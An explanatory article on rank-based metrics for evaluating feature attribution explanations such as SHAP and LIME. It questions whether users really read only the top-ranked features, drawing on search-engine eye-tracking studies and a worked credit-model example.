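# Rank-based metrics for feature attribution explanations, and the assumption that users read the top features

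## How feature attributions become ranked lists

A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A credit model's features might include an applicant's income and number of missed payments. Models that classify text use words as features, and models that monitor machines use sensor readings. Many models combine their features in ways too complex for people to follow, so researchers have built methods that explain a single prediction after it is made. One common kind of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. A method that produces these numbers is called an explainer.

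People typically see feature attributions as a list with the largest first (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). Researchers who evaluate explainers therefore often score the list, and many of their metrics penalize mistakes near the top more than those further down. That makes sense if people read the top and skip the rest. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can change how an explainer is judged.

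In an invented additive credit model, each of eight features contributes its own number of points, and the score is their sum. One applicant scores 100 points below the average applicant. Missed payments account for 40 of those points, debt ratio (debts as a share of income) for 25, income for 12, years employed for 8, loan size for 6, account age for 4, recent credit enquiries for 3 and postcode for 2. The model is a good test case because it is simple enough to read the correct attributions directly, without an explainer.

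### Where the numbers come from

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, such as a review with some words deleted, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original. Each copy has weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of the formula are the attributions.

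*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of a case one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. When features interact, these changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose a model subtracts 30 points only if an applicant has both missed payments and heavy debt. Starting from an applicant with neither, whichever feature is added second accounts for the full 30-point drop, so averaging over the two orders attributes 15 points of it to each. The attributions and the average prediction always add up to the actual prediction.

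For a linear model with independent features the averaging collapses into a short formula,

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i]),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $w_i$ its weight in the model, $x_i$ its value for this case and $\mathrm{E}[x_i]$ its average value. If the credit model takes off 20 points per missed payment, the average applicant has missed one and this applicant has missed three, the attribution is $-20 \times (3-1) = -40$. For complicated models the exact calculation soon gets out of hand, because each of $d$ features calls for $2^{d-1}$ combinations of the others. Versions of SHAP that work on any model usually sample instead.

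Gradient methods use the model's derivatives, and researchers apply them mostly to neural networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on the network's score for a class, and they did it by taking the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel. A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a small change, which is a different thing from how much a feature has contributed. The credit model's derivative for missed payments is −20 whether the applicant has missed three or none. It also depends on units. If each percentage point of debt ratio costs one point of score, missed payments outrank debt ratio; write the same ratio as a fraction and its derivative becomes −100, which puts it first, though the model has not changed at all. (Pixels share a scale, so this does not trouble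 image work.)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which fixes much of this. The method starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and adds up each feature's derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. It then scales each total by how far that feature moved from its baseline value. The attributions sum to the change in the model's output between the two inputs. With the average applicant as the baseline, missed payments again get −40.

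"Importance" means different things in different tools. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, read a LIME coefficient as a rate of change and a SHAP value as a share of the prediction. They conclude that a small change to a feature that LIME marks as important should change the score, but that this does not always hold for SHAP. This difference in meaning also makes raw values harder to compare across methods than the order of the features. Nearly all the data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* also said that raw values are hard to compare.

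### From numbers to a list

An attribution ranking usually orders features by the absolute value of their attributions, largest first. The plotting code of shapiq, a package related to SHAP, does this in a single line.

Sorting by absolute value can place a feature that helps the applicant between two that hurt. All eight contributions in the credit example are negative, but if income had raised the score by 30 points, it would have come second, after missed payments at −40 and ahead of debt ratio at −25. SHAP's plots show the sign by colour, with red in the *waterfall plot* for contributions that raise the output and blue for those that lower it, but a metric based only on the order of the names does not distinguish the two. Other displays discard this information. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values before drawing their maps. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser heat map from a network's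 internal layers, keeps only the positive contributions (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). SHAP's bar chart for a whole dataset averages the absolute values, so a feature that adds 10 points for half the applicants and removes 10 for the other half gets a bar of length 10.

A ranking needs a rule for ordering features with equal scores, and that rule is often just the software's default. Hwang and colleagues, unusually, state theirs. For their main measures, they let the default sorting routine of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, order exact ties rather than giving tied features a shared average rank. For a separate check on the leading feature, they took whichever tied feature came first in the data. Two features with the same score can therefore be ordered differently in two calculations within the same study. Near-ties probably matter more in practice. In the credit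 example, recent enquiries and postcode are one point apart, so an error of a point or two in the attributions could swap them. Missed payments lead by 15 points, so an error of that size would not move them.

The software then cuts the list. The Python version of LIME returns at most 10 features for tables and text, and for images it highlights 5 regions, all supporting the prediction. SHAP's waterfall plot, which stacks the contributions from the average prediction to the actual one, shows 10 rows and merges the smallest features into the last row. SHAP's bar chart and beeswarm plot (one dot per case for each feature) also stop at 10, as does the waterfall plot in the R package shapviz. Users can change any of these defaults. The guide to the R version of lime advises keeping the number of features below 10 and labels the advice "personal opinion".

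SHAP and LIME, the two best-known tools, shorten the list at different stages. SHAP computes a value for every feature and hides the small ones when it draws the plot, so raising the limit brings them back. LIME limits the number of features in the formula itself, so at the default setting an eleventh feature has no coefficient and no rank. Anyone comparing a LIME list with a full SHAP ranking has to decide how to treat the missing features. LIME's limit also changes the scores of the remaining features. The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares methods by overall order and top-ten membership rather than exact scores, because LIME spreads its explanation over fewer features and generally gives each a higher score.

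### The attention assumption

Top-weighted measures are based on the attention assumption, which is that users read the top features of an explanation and give little or no attention to the rest. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026), which proposes a measure for business use, states that "stakeholders focus on the top reasons driving a prediction" and that a swap between the 14th and 15th features is inconsequential. Its measure therefore weights each feature in proportion to one over its rank. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) makes the more cautious claim that in many settings only the most important features are of explanatory interest, which could be true even of a user who reads every line.

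There are other reasons to concentrate on the top features, but they are not evidence about what users pay attention to. Features low in the list have smaller effects on the model's output, and plotting software may not show them. The education thesis compares the top ten features because a teacher can act on only a few, however many the teacher has read. In the credit example, all eight features fit on a default plot, so the display limit would not explain why a loan officer missed the seventh.

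### What an evaluation can ask

An evaluator can judge an attribution ranking by whether it is faithful to the model, that is, whether the features at the top are the ones that drive the output. This requires a reference ranking, an order that the evaluator takes as correct. Ribeiro and colleagues got something close to one by training models that used at most ten features for any case, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features, though the test did not check their order. A ranking that is faithful to the model can still be wrong about the world, because the model itself may be wrong. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5 per cent read the explanations as evidence about the data themselves.

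A feature ranking can also change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose credit application was rejected by a model. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. Ghorbani and colleagues used a harsher test of stability, searching for alterations to images that were too slight for a person to notice and that changed the explanation but not the prediction. A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. For example, an explainer that gave every applicant the same list would be stable but mostly wrong. Hwang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. Replacing SHAP's sample of comparison data with a clustered summary made the rankings much more stable between runs, but often moved them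 further from the ranking produced with the full data.

An evaluator can also ask whether the explanation helps a reader do something, which requires testing it with readers. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten of them trusted it before they saw any explanations, and three did afterwards. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for part of the change. Still, a test like this measures an explanation's effect on readers, which comparing two rankings cannot do. A top-weighted measure usually compares a ranking with a reference, so it looks like a test of truth or stability, but its weights are based on a belief about readers.

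The word "important" is also ambiguous. A feature can be important because it has a large effect on the model's output, which is how the list is sorted, or because it matters for the reader's purpose. Often the same feature is both, but not always. Postcode moves the applicant's score by only 2 points, yet a reviewer checking for discrimination may care about it more than any other feature in the list, since a postcode can stand in for race. An applicant who wants a better score next week cannot undo missed payments but can ask for a smaller loan, so loan size, at 6 points, is more useful for them to know about. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. An ID number should not appear in an explanation at all, so a developer would want to know about it even if it ranked last.

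Two explainers rank the credit model's features. Explainer A ranks the top three features correctly and reverses the order of the other five. Explainer B puts all the features in the correct order except debt ratio, which it ranks seventh.

| Place | Reference ranking (points lost) | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (40) | Missed payments | Missed payments |
| 2 | Debt ratio (25) | Debt ratio | Income |
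| 3 | Income (12) | Income | Years employed |
| 4 | Years employed (8) | Postcode | Loan size |
| 5 | Loan size (6) | Recent enquiries | Account age |
| 6 | Account age (4) | Account age | Recent enquiries |
| 7 | Recent enquiries (3) | Loan size | Debt ratio |
| 8 | Postcode (2) | Years employed | Postcode |

Explainer A puts four features in exactly the right place and Explainer B puts only two, but B's list can be corrected by moving one feature, while A's needs four moves. The five features that A misorders total 23 points, and the one that B misplaces has 25. A's error also helps the discrimination reviewer, because it moves postcode up to fourth. Which explainer is better depends on how much an error matters at each place in the list, and every measure weights those places differently.

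## Where the assumption about user attention comes from

The assumption that users read a ranking from the top is older than research on explaining models. It comes from the evaluation of search engines, which return lists far too long for anyone to read in full. A relevant document in 800th place helps almost nobody, so researchers designed measures that assume a reader starts at the top and stops at some point. Researchers later applied these measures, with the same assumption, to explanations.

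### The imaginary readers

*Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002) proposed discounted cumulative gain, which nDCG normalizes to a scale from 0 to 1. Järvelin and Kekäläinen took it as obvious that a relevant document is worth less the lower it ranks, because the user is less likely to look at it. The reasons include time, effort, and what the user has already learned from the documents above.

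Järvelin and Kekäläinen's discount divides a document's gain by the logarithm of its place. With base 2, a document in 8th place keeps a third of its value and one in 1,024th place keeps a tenth. The base represents the reader's patience, with 2 for an impatient searcher and 10 for a fairly patient one. They thought that bases from 2 to 10 would suit most evaluations, but called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The discount applies only after the place equal to the base, so base 10 leaves the first ten places at full value and would not discount any of the credit model's eight features.

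They also considered dividing by the rank itself but rejected it as too steep, since only the first few documents would really matter. Văduva and colleagues' measure for business explanations uses these 1/rank weights.

Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, proposed a different model, in which the reader always looks at the first item and then continues to each next item with a fixed probability $p$, called persistence. The reader reaches place $i$ with probability $p^{\,i-1}$ and reads $1/(1-p)$ items on average, which is 2 items when $p$ is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.95. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) uses the same kind of geometric weights to compare two rankings.

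These readers are easier to compare than they look. As Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, in *Users Versus Models*, showed in 2013, a set of falling position weights $W$ implies a probability of reading on after each place,

$$C(i) = \frac{W(i+1)}{W(i)}.$$

A common version of discounted cumulative gain uses weights of $1/\log_2(i+1)$. These weights imply a reader who continues past the first item with probability 0.63 and past the seventh with probability 0.95. This probability rises down the list, whereas Moffat and Zobel's reader is equally likely to continue after every item. The table gives the probability that each reader reaches a given rank.

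| Position weight | 2nd place | 4th place | 7th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One over rank | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 63% | 43% | 33% |
| Persistence, $p = 0.5$ | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| Persistence, $p = 0.75$ | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| Persistence, $p = 0.95$ | 95% | 86% | 74% |

Explainer B ranked debt ratio, the second most important feature, seventh. Between 2 and 74 per cent of readers would read that far, depending on the row. All five rows are "top-weighted", so the label alone is a poor guide to how much a measure will penalize B.

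Click models, which researchers use to interpret search logs, treat attention as a quantity to estimate. Under what is known as the examination hypothesis, a user clicks on a result only after looking at it and finding it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant}).$$

If 30 per cent of users look at a result and half of those find it relevant, 15 per cent of all users click on it. A result may therefore get few clicks because it is irrelevant or because it is ranked where few users look.

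*Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fairness towards the providers of ranked items, sets each position weight in nDCG equal to the probability that a user examines that position. An eye tracker can measure this probability, so the discount could be based on evidence. But Li and colleagues simulated it, using $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ for the first five places and zero below, which is the usual discount with a cutoff.

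### What searchers look at

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker and got usable recordings from 29 Cornell undergraduates as they answered ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more. Attention then dropped, with a break around the sixth or seventh result, where the visible part of the page usually ended. Students who scrolled past that point spread their attention more evenly over the remaining results.

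None of the formulas in the table has that shape. The logarithmic weights give second place 63 per cent of the weight of first, but the two received nearly equal attention in the eye-tracking data. The original base-2 version fits better here because it doesn't discount the first two places. The break at the bottom of the screen also suggests that some of the decline was due to scrolling rather than rank.

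In a second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results. Some participants saw Google's list in reverse. They looked at significantly more results than people who saw the normal order, and the average position of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66. They also clicked fewer results per query, 0.64 compared with 0.80.

The average would have stayed at 2.66 if people had clicked purely by position, and risen to about 8.3 if they had followed the same documents down the list of ten. The actual figure is roughly a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3, so position strongly influenced clicks but didn't fully determine them. The reversed group had only five usable participants, so the exact fraction isn't very reliable.

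*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by much of the same team, attributed this behaviour to trust. Students preferred higher links even when the text shown for them was less relevant. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Students given the reversed list spent 37.6 seconds on a results page, against 16.5 seconds for the normal list, and their eyes came to rest 140 times instead of 57. Position still influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but this time relevance decided what they clicked.

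In both experiments people read further when the top of the list was bad. A fixed discount leaves this out, because it gives seventh place the same weight whether the first six items are excellent or useless. People reading explanations could behave the same way. A loan officer who finds postcode at the top of a list may well read the rest more carefully than one who finds missed payments there.

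Moffat and colleagues looked directly at when people stop. They tracked the eyes of 34 people working on search tasks and recorded, after each result viewed, whether the person went on to look at another. On average the chance was about 0.75 and hardly changed with rank, which looks like good news for the persistence model. (A glance back up the page also counted as going on, so the figure overstates how quickly people moved down.)

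People varied widely around this average, however. The estimated chance of continuing after the first result ranged from 0.57 for the least persistent person to 0.99 for the most persistent. The odds of continuing were also two thirds lower once people had found as many useful documents as they had expected to need. A statistical model that included such factors fitted the data far better than one with a single constant probability. A model that let the probability vary freely by rank did worse than the constant model, after a penalty for its extra complexity. On this evidence, rank is a rather poor guide to when a searcher will stop.

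Searchers still favour the top of the results page, even when an AI-written summary appears above the usual links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tested 36 people on such pages. The top left, where the summary now sits, drew the most attention, and participants engaged with the summary significantly more than with the links.

### How the assumption reached explanations

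Researchers on explanations have usually defended the attention assumption with an argument about the mind rather than with search data. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Robust Ranking Explanations* that most people can interpret only the top few features because human cognition is limited, and used this to justify a training method that keeps the top features stable. In an earlier paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), the same team went further and treated top-k overlap as representing how human perception works.

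Both papers are right that ordinary distance between two sets of attributions counts every feature equally, so it can miss a change at the top. In one of their image examples, the altered explanation that was closer to the original by ordinary distance (0.07 against 0.10) shared only 36 per cent of its top 50 features, while the other shared 92 per cent. This proves that distance and top-feature overlap can disagree, but finding out which one matches what a person would notice requires a study with people.

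Both papers cite Saaty and Ozdemir's *Why the Magic Number Seven Plus or Minus Two* (2003) for the limit on cognition. The number comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can handle only about seven items at once. Saaty and Ozdemir wrote about a decision method in which people compare options two at a time, and argued that beyond about seven options it becomes too hard to spot which comparison is inconsistent with the others.

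That is a reasonable argument for keeping explanations short, especially if readers have to weigh all the features against one another. But it doesn't show which features a reader will skip or whether reading starts at the top, and readers could still go through a longer list one line at a time. The upper limit of seven plus or minus two is also nine, which would cover all eight features in the credit example.

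The cutoffs in the 2023 paper don't follow from the citation either. Chen and colleagues used the top 8 features for tabular data, the top 50 for handwritten digits and brain networks, and the top 100 for small colour photographs. Nobody holds 100 separate pixels in mind. A person may well see a patch of pixels as one thing, but then the number of patches matters, and top-k overlap on pixels doesn't measure that.

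Credit law gives a firmer reason to care about the top of a list. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for turning down an application, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The official commentary that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau republished in 2011 sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. One method it accepts for lenders with scoring systems is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which is how the points in the credit example work.

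An accurate notice with four reasons would list missed payments, debt ratio, income and years employed, which together account for 85 of the 100 points the applicant lost. A lender using Explainer B would list loan size instead of debt ratio, and the four reasons would account for only 66 points. Explainer A's notice would account for 79, but would give postcode as a reason. This comparison needs no assumption about user attention, because an applicant can't read a reason that isn't on the notice.

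However, this supports a cutoff rather than a gradual discount. Swapping the first and second features leaves the same four reasons on the notice, but swapping the fourth and fifth replaces one of them. The commentary's advice is also a regulator's judgement about what helps applicants, and the commentary cites no reading study to support it. The advice was written for consumers and gives no reason to think that a loan officer or a developer would stop at four.

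### Are features like documents?

In one task, Moffat and colleagues asked searchers to find the name of a band's latest album. A searcher can stop at the first page that gives the name, because the results below it no longer matter. But a single feature usually does not explain a whole prediction. If missed payments account for 40 of the 100 points an applicant lost, a reader who stops there does not learn what accounts for the other 60.

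A reader who stops early can also misunderstand the feature they did read. In the earlier model, where missed payments and heavy debt lower the score by 30 points only when they occur together, SHAP attributes 15 points to each. Someone who reads only the first line would conclude that missed payments lower the score by 15 points, when on their own they don't lower it at all.

Documents can also overlap. A second article on soil erosion may mostly repeat the first, which is part of why Järvelin and Kekäläinen thought later documents were worth less. In an additive model, each feature adds its own points to the score, so the 25 points for debt ratio do not repeat anything in the line above.

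Reading a feature also takes less effort than reading a search result. A feature is a name and a number, while a search result has a title, an extract and a web address, plus a whole page to open. Some of the drop in attention on search pages came from scrolling, and eight features fit on one screen. In Moffat and colleagues' data, the last result people looked at was often the seventh, at the bottom of the screen, or the tenth, at the end of the page. If people read explanations the same way, many would reach the end of a short list.

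When attributions are shown as bars, a reader can compare the sizes of eight bars without reading any names, and can see roughly how much the small ones add up to. But the longest bars are at the top and probably draw the eye there. Image explanations may not include a list, in which case the reader has no first line to start from.

Still, there is a good case for carrying the assumption over from search engines. A search engine's order is a guess about what the user wants, and the ninth result may be the best one. In an attribution ranking, each feature is guaranteed to have a score no larger than the one above it. A loan officer who has read as far as income, at 12 points, knows that no single remaining feature takes off more than 12, so someone who only wants the main reasons can sensibly stop there. The five remaining features could still take off up to 60 points between them, though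 in this case they take off 23. The guarantee covers only the explainer's own scores, so it would not protect a reader of Explainer B, who would see a small score next to debt ratio as well.

People also favour the top of short lists. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, paid online workers to choose the best answer to questions about English, with the answers in random order. When there were eight answers, workers favoured those near the top. The bias grew when the researchers sorted the answers by a number shown beside each one, supposedly its votes from earlier users. The numbers were random, but the top four answers still got 68 per cent of the choices. A list of eight items sorted by a number looks a lot like a feature attribution.

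The effect was not universal, since workers chose the second answer more often when they saw only two answers and no numbers. They also had to pick a single answer, which readers of explanations usually don't have to do. The experiment is most relevant to readers who want to know the main reason for a decision, because that task is the closest to looking up an album title. Readers also seem likely to lose attention partway through explanations that take effort to read in full, such as those covering hundreds of words for a text model or hundreds of sensors on a machine.

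Järvelin and Kekäläinen would probably not have objected to different discounts for different readers. They asked evaluators to describe the user they assumed and defend the choice, and warned that otherwise "an arbitrary choice is committed, perhaps unconsciously." For a notice with room for four reasons, an evaluator could give the first four places equal weight and the rest none. Every place should count the same if the reader is a developer checking whether a medical model uses patients' ID numbers.

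## How a ranking is turned into a score

The table shows how two explainers' lists score against the reference ranking. Explainer A reverses the last five features, and Explainer B moves debt ratio from second to seventh.

| Measure | What it compares | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | How far each feature has moved | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's correlation | The order within each pair of features | 0.29 | 0.64 |
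| Top-3 overlap | Which features are in the first three places | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average precision, top three | How early the three main features appear | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| nDCG | How many points are near the top | 0.988 | 0.931 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | Overlap at every depth | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | The same, with more weight on the top | 0.97 | 0.81 |

B does better on the two correlations, which give every rank equal weight, and A does better on all the other measures. For several of these measures, changing a setting alone can also change whether A or B does better.

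### Measures without a discount

Spearman's correlation takes the difference $d_i$ between a feature's places in the two rankings, squares it and adds up the squares for all $n$ features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. In A's list, postcode and years employed are each four places off, and recent enquiries and loan size are each two places off. The squares of these differences add up to 40, which gives a score of 0.52. In B's list, debt ratio is five places too low and five other features are each one place too high, so the squares add up to 30 and the score is 0.64.

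Kendall's correlation is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 28 for eight features. A reverses ten pairs, all among its last five features, while B reverses five, all of which include debt ratio.

Krishna and colleagues use a simpler version, pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs in the right order (0.64 for A and 0.82 for B). They calculate it over features that the user picks, because some data scientists reported checking particular comparisons, such as whether salary outranks credit score. The choice of features can therefore determine whether A or B scores higher. A scores 1 and B scores 0 on debt ratio and income alone, but the scores are reversed on years employed, loan size and account age.

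Using either correlation assumes that the reader goes through the whole list and minds an error equally wherever it occurs. Swapping the first two features, missed payments and debt ratio, lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.976, and so does swapping the last two, recent enquiries and postcode. But the first two are 15 points apart and the last two only one point apart, so even someone who reads every line would probably mind the first swap more.

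A measure can allow for this by weighting each pair by the gap in points between its features. The ten pairs that A reverses have gaps totalling 30 points, while the five that B reverses total 92. A now scores better than B without any assumption about attention. A can therefore be favoured because its errors are low in the list, where people may not look, and separately because they are small. Measures that combine attribution sizes with a position discount mix these two reasons.

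### Cutoffs

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of features that two lists have in common in their top $k$, divided by $k$.

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The implied reader reads the top $k$ lines, ignores their order and sees nothing below them. A scores higher when $k$ is 2 or 3, and B scores higher when $k$ is 5, 6 or 7. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for a dataset with seven features, which would favor B here. At $k = 4$ the two tie, although A's top four lines omit a feature worth 8 points and B's omit one worth 25.

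Rank agreement is stricter, counting a feature only if it is in the same place in the top $k$ of both lists. At $k = 5$, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.20, which reverses the result for overlap. B scores low because moving debt ratio down shifts five other features up by one place each, and a feature that is even one place out gets no credit. Rank agreement therefore suits a reader who cares about exact positions more than one who just wants to know the main reasons.

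Sign agreement requires a shared feature to have the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement also requires the same rank. If both explainers get every sign right, sign agreement equals top-k overlap. If A instead listed debt ratio as *helping* the applicant, its sign agreement at $k = 3$ would fall from 1 to 0.67, but every score in the first table would stay the same. This error is serious, and a reader of the top three lines would probably notice it.

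Cutoffs also depend on what counts as a feature. Krishna and colleagues considered top-k measures meaningless for single pixels, so for images they applied these measures only to larger patches.

### nDCG, step by step

A cutoff drops abruptly from full weight to none. Position discounts make the drop gradual. Measures of this kind, as Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, describes them, add up a gain times a discount for each place:

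$$M = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \text{gain}(r) \times \text{discount}(r).$$

In the credit example, the contributions are all negative, so an evaluator can drop the minus signs and use the number of points each feature took off the score as its gain. With the common discount of $1/\log_2(r+1)$, each place in the three lists adds the following amount.

| Place | Discount | Reference | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
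| 1 | 1.00 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Sum, before rounding | | 70.6 | 69.7 | 65.7 |

Each sum is a ranking's discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The reference ranking has the highest possible DCG because it matches the largest gains with the largest weights. Dividing each ranking's DCG by that maximum gives its normalized DCG (nDCG), which is 0.988 for A and 0.931 for B.

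Carterette interprets the discount at each place as the share of readers who get that far, which makes DCG the average number of points a reader takes in. Under this interpretation, readers of the reference list take in 70.6 of the 100 points on average, and readers of B's list take in about 5 fewer. About 30 per cent of readers would continue past the eighth feature if the list were longer.

With the original weights of Järvelin and Kekäläinen in base 2, B drops to 0.879 while A barely changes, at 0.985. In base 10, which discounts none of the eight places, both score exactly 1. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also calculated a score at every depth of the ranking. Evaluators now often report the score at a single depth k, written nDCG@k. With the common discount, nDCG@3 is 1 for A and 0.835 for B.

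### The choice of gain

Search evaluators usually get gains from people who grade each document's relevance. Features have no such grades, so whoever evaluates an explainer has to choose the gains. The table uses the common discount throughout and varies only the gain.

| Gain | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the top three features, 0 for the rest | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 1 for the top four features, 0 for the rest | 0.955 | 0.962 |
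| Inverted rank (8 for the first feature, 1 for the last) | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| $2^{\text{inverted rank}} - 1$ | 0.989 | 0.932 |
| Points | 0.988 | 0.931 |
| $2^{\text{points}} - 1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With yes/no gains, B wins if four features count as important instead of three, because years employed, which A ranks last, then counts as much as debt ratio. Inverted ranks distinguish more levels of importance, but they treat the step from 40 points to 25 the same as the step from 3 to 2, and A's lead almost disappears. Much of A's lead under the points version therefore comes from the sizes of the attributions.

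Exponential gains restore the lead by making each rank worth about twice the one below. They suit grades on a short scale, such as the 0 to 4 given as an example in PyTorch-Ignite's *ignite.metrics.rec_sys.NDCG*, but not the credit model's points. Missed payments get a gain of about a trillion, which far outweighs the other gains, so B scores 0.99999 despite ranking the second most important feature seventh. Writing the points as fractions of 100, so that missed payments count as 0.40, lowers B's score to 0.931. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.ndcg_score* uses the true scores directly as gains, so a change of units cancels out in the ratio. Two standard nDCG functions can therefore penalize B's mistake by very different amounts, even when given the same attributions.

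A third function uses only the order of the features. The nDCG function in Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.metrics* module, a set of tools for validating model explanations, takes the ranking to be checked and a "ground truth" ranking, and divides the DCG of the first by the highest DCG possible. It receives no attributions, so the gains can depend only on places in the reference ranking, and a 15-point lead counts the same as a 1-point lead. The function also stops at ten features by default, which makes no difference to the credit model but would ignore 50 features in a list of 60. With this cutoff, the score assumes that readers' attention fades gradually over the first ten lines and then ends.

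(nDCG also appears inside some methods that explain search engines, such as the one that Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, propose, but there it scores the search results being explained and not the list of features.)

### Average precision

Average precision compares a ranking with a set of important features whose internal order does not matter. Precision at a given place is the share of features so far that belong to the set. The measure takes the precision at each place where an important feature appears, adds these figures up and divides by the number of important features, as Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting User Preferences*, describes for search results:

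$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \text{rel}(r) \times \text{precision}(r),$$

where $R$ is the size of the set and $\text{rel}(r)$ is 1 if the feature in place $r$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise. If the top three features form the set, A's precision is 1 at all three places. B has missed payments and income in its first two places, with a precision of 1 at both, but debt ratio only arrives in seventh place, where three of the seven features so far are important. Its average is $(1 + 1 + 3/7)/3 = 0.81$.

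Average precision implies a rather strange reader. Carterette shows that it corresponds to someone who stops only at relevant items and is equally likely to stop at any of them. A third of B's readers would therefore read as far as debt ratio, in seventh place, while a third of A's would stop at the third feature. Their attention depends on where the important features are ranked and does not fade at a fixed rate. B scores lower because its readers have to pass four less important features to reach debt ratio, not because some of them give up.

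Moffat and Zobel objected that average precision depends on recall, the share of relevant items found, which a user can't judge. The objection also applies to explanations, since someone who has read the first three lines of B's list can't know that one of the three main reasons is still to come. The size of the set also matters, as it does with yes/no gains. If the set contains the top four features, B scores higher, by 0.89 to 0.88.

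### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced RBO to compare two rankings directly, including rankings that are incomplete or have only some items in common. That is useful for explanations, since a LIME list may stop at ten features while a SHAP ranking covers all of them. RBO takes the top-k overlap at every depth and averages it with geometric weights. If $A_d$ is the overlap at depth $d$,

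$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

Here $p$ is again the probability that a reader continues to the next line, so $(1-p)\,p^{\,d-1}$ is the share of readers who stop at depth $d$. RBO is the average overlap readers would find if each compared the lines they had read in one list with the same number of lines from the top of the other. When $p$ is 0.9, readers read ten lines on average.

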